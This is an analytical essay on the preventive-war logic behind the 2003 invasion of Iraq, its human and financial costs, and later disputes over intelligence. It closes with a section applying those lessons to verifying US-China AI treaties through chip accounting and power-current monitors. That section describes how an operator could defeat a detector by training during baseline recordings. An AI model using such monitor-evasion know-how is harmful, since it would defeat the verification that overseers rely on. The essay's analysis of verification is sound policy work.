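One explanation for attacks on suspected nuclear programmes starts from the fact that nuclear weapons take years to build, which gives a stronger rival time to attack. If the rival could see everything, it could threaten to attack as soon as work began. The weaker country would know that it could not succeed and would not try, so there would be no war. But a rival that cannot see everything may miss a secret programme until it is too late to stop it. It may therefore attack on suspicion, and sometimes the suspicion will be wrong.

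A simplified version of the condition for attacking is:

chance of a secret programme × harm if it succeeds > cost of war

Suppose a nuclear-armed Iraq would do 1,000 units of harm and a war would do 50. War would then be worthwhile if the chance of a successful secret programme were above 5 per cent. If the war did only 10 units of harm, a chance above 1 per cent would be enough. Debs and Monteiro compare American policy to the "one percent doctrine" that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as a certainty.

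In their view, the attacks of September 2001 made American leaders less confident that they would detect a threat in time and more afraid of what might happen if they did not. Those leaders also expected a war with Iraq to bring few losses. A war with North Korea would have brought far greater losses, because its conventional weapons could do great damage to American allies. This explains why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme.

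David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed with much of this but made three objections to Debs and Monteiro. He said American leaders were convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, and that a theory about rational doubt cannot explain why they held a false belief so firmly. He also thought the theory ignored Saddam's efforts to confuse several audiences at once, including Iran and his own population. Finally, he argued that the administration had badly underestimated the cost of the war because it failed to consider what governing Iraq would involve.

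Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain that Iraq was building weapons, but could not rule it out. They accepted that the administration had demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof. They said that misperceptions and multiple audiences played a part, but that the war could have happened without them.

Lake's objection about cost is the most damaging. If the war in the example really cost 500 units, the required probability would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. A government that ignores most of the likely cost can use almost any suspicion to justify an attack. Lake was less fair in saying that Saddam did not try to show he had disarmed. By early 2003 Iraq was digging up destroyed bombs and offering witnesses, though it had started late and was still hiding some things. Debs and Monteiro made a similar mistake when they wrote that Saddam refused to acknowledge that his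 nuclear programme had been dismantled. Iraq had said in its declaration that it had no such programme.

Debs and Monteiro's theory also depends on how well the stronger country can detect a secret nuclear programme. They reason that better detection makes a preventive war less likely. Detection had improved by March 2003, because IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq and were ready to continue monitoring it for years. They had visited the suspected sites and found no sign of a nuclear programme.

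## What the mistake cost

American troops took Baghdad within three weeks of invading, but the fighting went on for years. An insurgency against the occupation turned into a civil war between Sunni and Shia militias, and in 2014 the extremist group Islamic State seized much of the north.

### Iraqi deaths

Researchers have measured the deaths in two ways. Volunteers in Britain and the United States founded Iraq Body Count in January 2003 to record every violent civilian death they could document from press reports and hospital, morgue and official records. *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* gives the project's running totals. Other researchers asked a sample of households who had died, then scaled up the answers to the whole population. WHO's *New study estimates 151 000 violent Iraqi deaths since 2003 invasion* (2008) describes a survey of 9,345 households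 by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization. *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq* summarises a smaller survey led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University, and *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) reports on the latest one.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003 to early 2025 | Documented violent deaths of civilians | 187,499 to 211,046 |
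| Iraq Body Count | 2003 to early 2025 | Violent deaths, including combatants | 300,000 |
| WHO and the Iraqi government | March 2003 to June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 |
| Burnham's survey | March 2003 to July 2006 | Violent deaths | 601,027 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003 to June 2011 | Deaths above the prewar rate, from any cause | 461,000 |

A count misses deaths that nobody reported. Hagopian and colleagues cite a comparison with leaked American military records, which found that Iraq Body Count had captured fewer than a quarter of the deaths recorded there. A New York Times reporter told them that the newspaper could not cover all of the many assassinations that happened every day.

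Surveys can pick up such deaths, but they multiply a few answers by a very large number. Hagopian and colleagues visited 2,000 households and recorded 383 deaths over ten years, about 75 of them violent. They found that the annual death rate rose from 2.89 per 1,000 people before the war to 4.55 during it. In a population of roughly 29 million, over eight and a third years, the increase comes to:

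(4.55 − 2.89) ÷ 1,000 × 29 million × 8.33 ≈ 401,000

Using a separate population figure for each year, the researchers estimated that the war caused 405,000 deaths, with a 95 per cent uncertainty interval from 48,000 to 751,000. They then added about 56,000 deaths for families who had fled abroad and could not be interviewed. They counted every death in those families as a result of the war, although some of these people would have died anyway.

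Their total is also higher because it includes people who died when hospitals, water supplies and other services broke down. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) used the same data to estimate that about 200,000 people had died violently by mid-2011, or 140,000 based on what people said about their brothers and sisters.

Spagat, an economist, compared all the surveys with the body count and found that most of them broadly agreed. For the period to mid-2006, the body count with combatants added gives 77,000 violent deaths, and the later survey gives 71,000 or 110,000, depending on the method. The WHO figure is higher mainly because its researchers made two upward corrections that together roughly doubled it.

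Burnham's survey estimate is far outside this range. The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose essential facts about his methods, and Spagat cites evidence that some of the data were fabricated. Spagat also rejects a 2007 poll that put violent deaths at over a million, and a 2004 survey whose interviewers stayed close to a few main roads.

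Spagat puts violent deaths in the first 20 years at roughly 200,000, including combatants. Iraq Body Count's total of 300,000 is more plausible, since its civilian count alone is about 200,000. The surveys Spagat trusts ranged from 17 per cent below the body count to 90 per cent above it. If the same margins apply to the whole period, the true number is between about 250,000 and 570,000.

American and allied troops killed a minority of these people. Hicks and colleagues studied 92,614 civilian deaths from the first five years and attributed 12 per cent to coalition forces and 11 per cent to forces fighting them. In 74 per cent of cases, the killers were unknown. Families in the 2011 survey blamed the coalition more often, for 35 per cent of violent deaths in their households, but that figure is based on only 26 deaths.

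### Soldiers, refugees and money

Nearly 4,500 American service members died in the war between 2003 and the withdrawal in December 2011, and more than 30,000 were wounded. Britain lost 179, and other allied countries about 140.

United Nations sources cited by Hagopian and colleagues estimated that 1.7 million Iraqis had left the country by 2011, though other estimates were as high as 2.4 million. More than 1.3 million others had moved within Iraq. After Islamic State's advance in 2014, about six million people fled their homes, according to the International Organization for Migration, although most later returned.

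The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria since 2003. Veterans' care until 2050 brings the total to about $2.9 trillion. These figures include interest on borrowing and increases in the ordinary defence budget, so they are much higher than the $815 billion that the Congressional Research Service counted in direct war spending on Iraq up to 2014. Even $815 billion is over 13 times the $50 to 60 billion that the White House budget director had suggested in December 2002. The Iraq Inquiry put Britain's direct costs at £9.2 billion or more.

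### How much the judgment on the declaration caused

Not all of these costs follow from the judgment that Iraq's declaration was false. How many depends on whether the United States would have invaded anyway, which the scholars whose work Stieb reviews still dispute.

If American leaders went to war mainly because they feared Iraqi weapons, the mistake was a main cause of the war. Tod Lindberg, who backed the invasion in 2003, writes that most supporters like him would have preferred to continue President Clinton's policy if they had known the intelligence was wrong. If leaders instead used the weapons as a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance, the mistake mattered mainly because it helped them win support.

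Unless war was certain anyway, the mistake accounts for some of the deaths, and the number can be large even if war was already likely. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance of an invasion whatever American officials believed about Iraq's weapons. The mistake then accounts for the other 20 per cent, or 60,000 of a total of 300,000 deaths.

The judgment that the declaration was false probably had less effect than the underlying belief that Iraq had banned weapons. Congress had voted to authorise war in October 2002, two months before Iraq submitted the document. If officials had called the declaration unproven but still believed that Iraq had the weapons, the invasion might well have gone ahead at about the same time.

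The verdict mattered more in Britain, where the government's legal case required Iraq to have committed a further material breach. On 15 March 2003 Blair's office confirmed to the attorney general that the prime minister believed Iraq had done so. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish exactly what he based that view on. Parliament approved the war three days later. The invasion might have gone ahead without Britain, because Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, had said publicly that American forces could go in without British ones.

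Decisions made after the invasion also added to the death toll. In May 2003, for example, the occupation authorities disbanded the Iraqi army for reasons other than the declaration, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without work.

### Doubts about later warnings

David Kay told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", a remark quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq’s missing WMD, written at the time*. Governments that later made claims based on secret intelligence had to contend with people's memory of this failure, even when the claims were correct.

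On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Britain's JIC judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. When David Cameron, the prime minister, asked Parliament to support military action in principle, he acknowledged that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He lost the vote on 29 August by 285 to 272. UN inspectors confirmed in September that the attackers had used sarin. Iraq was only part of the reason for the defeat, as some members accepted the intelligence but doubted that air strikes would do any good.

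American officials met similar doubts in early 2022, when they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. On 3 February a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to stage a fake attack as a pretext, but he would not release the evidence. Matt Lee of the Associated Press answered, "I remember WMDs in Iraq." Two weeks later Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the Security Council he knew some people were recalling past intelligence failures, but he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Russia invaded on 24 February.

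The doubts about Ukraine had other causes. France's most senior general said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Similar reasoning about what was plausible had misled analysts about Iraq. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared that public warnings would cause panic and damage the economy. So it is unclear how much more other governments would have done without the Iraq war.

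### The inspectors' reputation and the value of disarming

The war improved the inspectors' reputation but ended their work in Iraq. The IAEA and ElBaradei won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. In 2007 the Security Council closed UNMOVIC, the only UN body that had experts on biological weapons and missiles ready to inspect a country. In the British debate on Syria, the opposition wanted Parliament to wait for the UN inspectors' findings, and few members could have dismissed those findings as easily as the government had dismissed Blix's.

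Inspectors could still be deceived. Under threat of American strikes, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients in 2013, and an international mission removed or destroyed them. The inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. Unlike the gaps in Iraq's declaration, these concealed a remaining capability, and in April 2017 Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

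Other governments drew different conclusions about whether it was safe to disarm. North Korea's foreign ministry said in April 2003 that Iraq showed that disarming through inspections invited war. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, but it had been working on one since long before the invasion, so Iraq's example may have done more to justify the program than to motivate it.

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, while others pointed out that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had also halted its work on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003, because of international pressure. But in 2011 NATO air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited his fall as further proof that a government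 should not give up such weapons.

### Iraq as a precedent in the dispute over Iran

People compared Iran with Iraq again in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. President Trump said he did not care about this finding, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called it "irrelevant".

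The two governments' officials had reversed their roles since 2003, when American leaders relied on their agencies' mistaken estimate. A second dispute was over the damage from the strikes. American officials said the strikes had destroyed key capabilities, while a Pentagon intelligence report and the head of the IAEA gave more cautious assessments. Al Majalla compared the administration's insistence on its own version with the Bush administration's use of claims about Iraqi weapons.

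The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump said Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Reason's *Same Lies, New War* (2026) pointed out that only months earlier he had described the main enrichment sites as "completely and totally obliterated", and likened his claims to Colin Powell's 2003 speech. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that both wars rested on false claims of an imminent nuclear threat. Treverton, in *US spy chief*, thought the new war had even less basis, because the invasion of Iraq had at least followed a vote in Congress and a flawed intelligence estimate.

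The administration insisted that the Iran and Iraq wars had nothing in common. In DW's *How the Iran war compares to the US's 2003 invasion of Iraq* (2026), the historian Roham Alvandi discussed the difficulties of comparing them. New Lines Magazine's *The Uncanny Echoes of Iraq in Trump’s War With Iran* acknowledged clear differences but argued that the wars were alike.

The most important difference between Iraq and Iran is in the evidence. Before the strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors had measured about 440 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, whereas Iraq's supposed stocks were inferred largely from missing records. The comparison is therefore weak on what Iran was capable of, and much stronger on the claim that it was about to build or use a weapon. After the strikes, Iran restricted the inspectors' access, and the agency could no longer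 confirm where the uranium was.

In November 2026 Iran cited the Iraqi case in its own defence, after Trump accused it of developing chemical and biological weapons. Open Magazine's *Is Iran the New Iraq?* reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, rejected the charge and recalled Powell's presentation. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons* quotes him asking whether the world was about to let American officials "deceive the public on a grand scale all over again". The Iraqi case is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind such a charge, but it does not make the charge false, since a guilty government could cite it just as easily.

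### The cost of missing a real programme

Iraq's history before 1991 shows how dangerous it can be to make the opposite mistake and accept a false declaration. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspectors who visited its declared reactors missed its enrichment programme.

Inspectors could not see the most urgent danger even at a site they visited. Under the crash programme of 1990, Iraqi scientists planned to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel for a bomb. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly found it all there, but Iraq intended to divert it before they could react. The scientists still faced serious technical problems when the Gulf War stopped their work.

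No one can reliably estimate the harm an Iraqi bomb would have done. By 1990 Saddam had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons on Iranian troops and on Iraqi Kurds, including an attack on Halabja in 1988 that killed up to 5,000 people. If he had invaded Kuwait a few years later with a nuclear weapon, other governments might not have dared to drive him out. The nuclear programme came to light only because he invaded before he had a bomb and lost, so its discovery owed more to his misjudgment than to inspectors or intelligence agencies.

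A government deciding when to accuse a rival should weigh these possible losses along with the deaths after 2003. It will set its threshold too high if it considers only the invasion of Iraq, and too low if it considers only 1990. After the Gulf War, the IAEA sought the power to look for undeclared work, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Wider access reduces the risk of either mistake, because it makes a hidden programme harder to miss and gives an innocent government more ways to show that it has none.

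## What the case shows about judging a rival's AI certification

Governments may one day have to judge each other's statements about artificial intelligence (AI), much as they had to judge Iraq's declaration. The United States and China have no treaty limiting their most advanced AI, but researchers have proposed several. Under such a treaty, each government would certify that its military AI, or its most capable AI systems, stayed within agreed limits, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

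### What governments could certify

Most of the proposals depend on counting and monitoring chips. To train an AI model, a company runs an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be kept in a monitored facility.

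Under a treaty like this, a government could certify how many chips it has, what training runs its companies carry out and what else its data centres do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. To test whether a declaration is correct, verifiers could repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results. To test whether it is complete, they could measure a data centre's power use and see whether the declared work accounts for all of it. They could also look for undeclared sites with satellites, interviews and whistleblowers.

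Researchers differ somewhat on how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues found in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done.

Governments would also worry about their secrets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector could learn much more than whether a government complies. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival with more doubts and a reason to demand more access. Iraq's fear of UNSCOM had a similar effect.

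Human control of weapons would be the hardest thing to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent test, and methods for examining a model's internals do not yet give conclusive evidence. A government could also show inspectors a weapon that waits for a human order, then change its software the next day.

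### The American and Chinese position in late 2026

By late 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments were discussing AI but had agreed on very little that anyone could check. In May they decided to open an official dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Tsinghua University CISS, 2026). In September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

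Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House had announced a narrower understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

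Bessent's own description leaves the main question open. In the same sentence he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which covers much less than "any military decisions". China has also used an unusually narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, which, according to Breaking Defense, counts only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once they are in use.

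Both governments could sincerely certify that humans controlled their weapons, and each could still accuse the other of lying. Iraq at least had a detailed resolution to answer, though British officials also tested its declaration against their own dossier. An agreement this vague would let each government judge the other's certification entirely by its own standard.

### A million chips, 30,000 of them missing

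Suppose that manufacturers' records show sales of 1,000,000 AI chips to a country. Inspectors locate 930,000 of them, and the country has records of scrapping 40,000:

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 40,000 = 30,000

This is a material balance like UNSCOM's, and it leaves 30,000 chips unaccounted for. Even if the sales figure and the inspectors' count are exact, the answer depends heavily on how well companies recorded what they threw away:

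| Quality of the scrapping records | Chips really scrapped | Chips still in existence but not located |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Companies recorded four in every five scrapped chips | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Companies recorded four in every seven | 70,000 | 0 |
| Companies secretly kept a quarter of the chips they recorded as scrapped | 30,000 | 40,000 |

Careless record-keeping could therefore explain the whole gap, while fraud could make the true number larger than the gap.

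A rival would have good reason to worry about 30,000 working chips. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, together they would reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in:

10²⁴ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 83,000 seconds, or about 23 hours

But that assumes the chips exist, still work, belong to one organisation and sit in a data centre with enough power and fast connections between them. Thirty thousand chips scattered among small companies and storerooms would be far less dangerous.

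The real figures are less complete than those in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is a sound use of the number. It is also harder to locate chips than to identify their owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

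Governments could do better with access to manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a census could find the great majority of chips fairly easily, but they think it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because governments might press companies to falsify records. Some chips will therefore probably remain unaccounted for, and a treaty that allowed no gap would put honest governments in breach from the start.

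### How often a monitor accuses an honest operator

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured false alarms as well as evasion. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant running a trained model or standing idle. A detector flagged any current that did not resemble these recordings. It caught all 188 periods of forbidden training that Kimpson hid among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

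One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. If the rate held for every chip, though, a cluster of 1,000 would produce:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,700 false alarms a day

Verifiers could not treat each of these alarms as a violation. They would need a second test to sort them, or a rule for ignoring isolated ones.

Kimpson also tested what happens when inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle. Without that record, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, even though the operator had not cheated. Kimpson regards this as a fairly safe kind of failure, because constant alarms show that something is wrong with the monitor. The Iraqi case gives less reason for confidence, since a government that already suspects cheating might take the alarms as proof of it.

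Other mistakes made the detector miss violations. When Kimpson used the idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the detector's examples of permitted work, the detector missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by training a model while inspectors made their recordings. Inspectors can sometimes discover such faults by openly running forbidden training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test did not expose every kind of tampering.

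### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Software is harder to account for than shells or bombs. At Al-Aziziyah, Iraqi workers dug up the remains of 104 bombs twelve years after their destruction. A deleted AI model leaves no such wreckage, and deleting one copy doesn't show whether others remain. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would fit on a single two-terabyte drive of a kind that Baker and colleagues price at $90. A government that really had destroyed every copy of a banned model would have even less to show inspectors than Iraq had.

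Large data centres, by contrast, are much easier to find than anything Iraq was accused of hiding. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. UNSCOM could count Iraq's imported missiles because they came from a single supplier, and almost all of the most advanced chips likewise come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

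Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing just by looking at it. Daley compares it to a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The inspectors who visited Al-Hakam in 1991 faced this problem.

Inspectors also have less time to check an AI certification. In March 2003, a few more months of inspections would probably have done little harm compared with a mistaken war. But once a company has trained and copied a forbidden model, inspectors may be unable to undo the violation, and Daley notes that detection then comes too late to serve as a warning.

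The United States could invade Iraq, but neither it nor China could invade the other without risking nuclear war. A false accusation between them would therefore be more likely to end their AI agreement than to lead to an invasion. Baker and colleagues list several possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, cyber or physical attacks, and abandoning the limits in return. If the accuser abandoned the limits, the accused government would have a strong reason to do the same, so a false accusation could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

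Both governments would also be judging each other year after year. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of making a false accusation in any one year. The chance that ten years pass without one is:

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.36

These lower stakes alone do not justify governments accusing more readily, because under the decision rule used earlier for Iraq, the threshold also depends on the harm from a missed violation. That harm could be very large if a secret lead in AI gave one country lasting dominance, but small if its rival could soon catch up.

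The comparison with Iraq is closer for weaker countries. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to bring other countries into the treaty or suppress their AI development. A small country that both powers suspected of hiding chips could face coercion much as Iraq did, and it would have little ability to resist.

### Safeguards and their limits

Having inspectors witness destruction would prevent the worst of the accounting problems Iraq had. If inspectors watched companies crush old chips and recorded the serial numbers, the 40,000 in the example would be a firm figure. The support for this safeguard is mainly an inference from Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight published proposals into categories that include chip registries and production tracking, but no category is specifically for witnessed scrapping. The safeguard cannot help with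 chips that companies scrapped before the treaty, and watching a model's deletion would prove little because somebody may have copied it.

Governments could also agree on which records to keep, and for how long. Published proposals already include chip registries and logs of what chips do. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a model's use would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running it. Because the data may be highly sensitive, they suggest, as one option, deleting it after perhaps a few days, especially if verifiers have found no discrepancies. Iraq's experience shows the risk of deleting records so soon, since the most damaging questions there concerned events more than ten years old. But longer storage would increase the risk of leaks, and even complete records can be false.

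For old chips with no records, the two sides could agree on an opening estimate and focus on monitoring from then on. UNMOVIC suggested something similar for questions about Iraq that could not be answered. But a government could hide chips within the estimate.

Standards of proof are easier to agree on before anyone is under suspicion. Daley proposes that governments decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences it should have. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to check satellites for nuclear warheads, shows how standards of proof could be set in numbers. Its inspection plan allows one false alarm per 1,000 checks, aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead, and includes a closer second inspection after every alarm.

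Such numbers are partly political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise keep demanding more certainty. A standard based on computing power will also become outdated as companies learn to train better models with fewer calculations.

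The Iraq case suggests two further rules. Missing records alone should justify more checks but should not count as a violation. Refusing access should be a separate offence with its own penalty. Baker and colleagues mention the second rule, but also mention the alternative of presuming that a government which refuses to cooperate is hiding something. That presumption can be wrong, as Saddam kept inspectors away from some buildings because he feared for his life. The weakness of both rules is that a cheating government may prefer a known penalty for obstruction to being caught with hidden chips.

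Independent technical review could have exposed several errors about Iraq earlier. The IAEA needed only weeks to recognise the Niger documents as forgeries. For AI, Daley proposes a panel trusted by both sides. It would test the monitoring methods in advance and publish its conclusions and their uncertainty, while keeping sensitive details secret. The Curveball affair suggests that the panel should also be able to question the sources behind an accusation and publish any dissent among the analysts. But intelligence agencies would often refuse to expose their sources, and the panel would be of little use if either government distrusted its members.

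Graded responses would leave room to correct a mistake. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps for ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of chips and finally partial penalties. With 30,000 chips missing, a rival could first ask for recycling companies' invoices, then recount the chips at a sample of sites. It would demand a shutdown only if it found signs that the missing chips were in use.

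A cheat could use each of these steps to gain time, and with 30,000 chips it might need only a day. A shutdown would remove that advantage at declared sites, but it would be expensive and would not stop a hidden cluster. Given a case like Iraq's, partial penalties are even riskier, because they would sometimes punish a government for records it had honestly lost.

Governments also need a reason to admit mistakes. Iraqi officials expected each new admission to reopen old files and prolong the sanctions. An AI treaty could allow corrections without penalty for a fixed period and state which checks would end each sanction. This proposal is an inference from the Iraqi case, and it addresses the assurance dilemma only if the accusing government keeps its word. A dishonest government could also exploit the penalty-free period by admitting only what its rival had already discovered.
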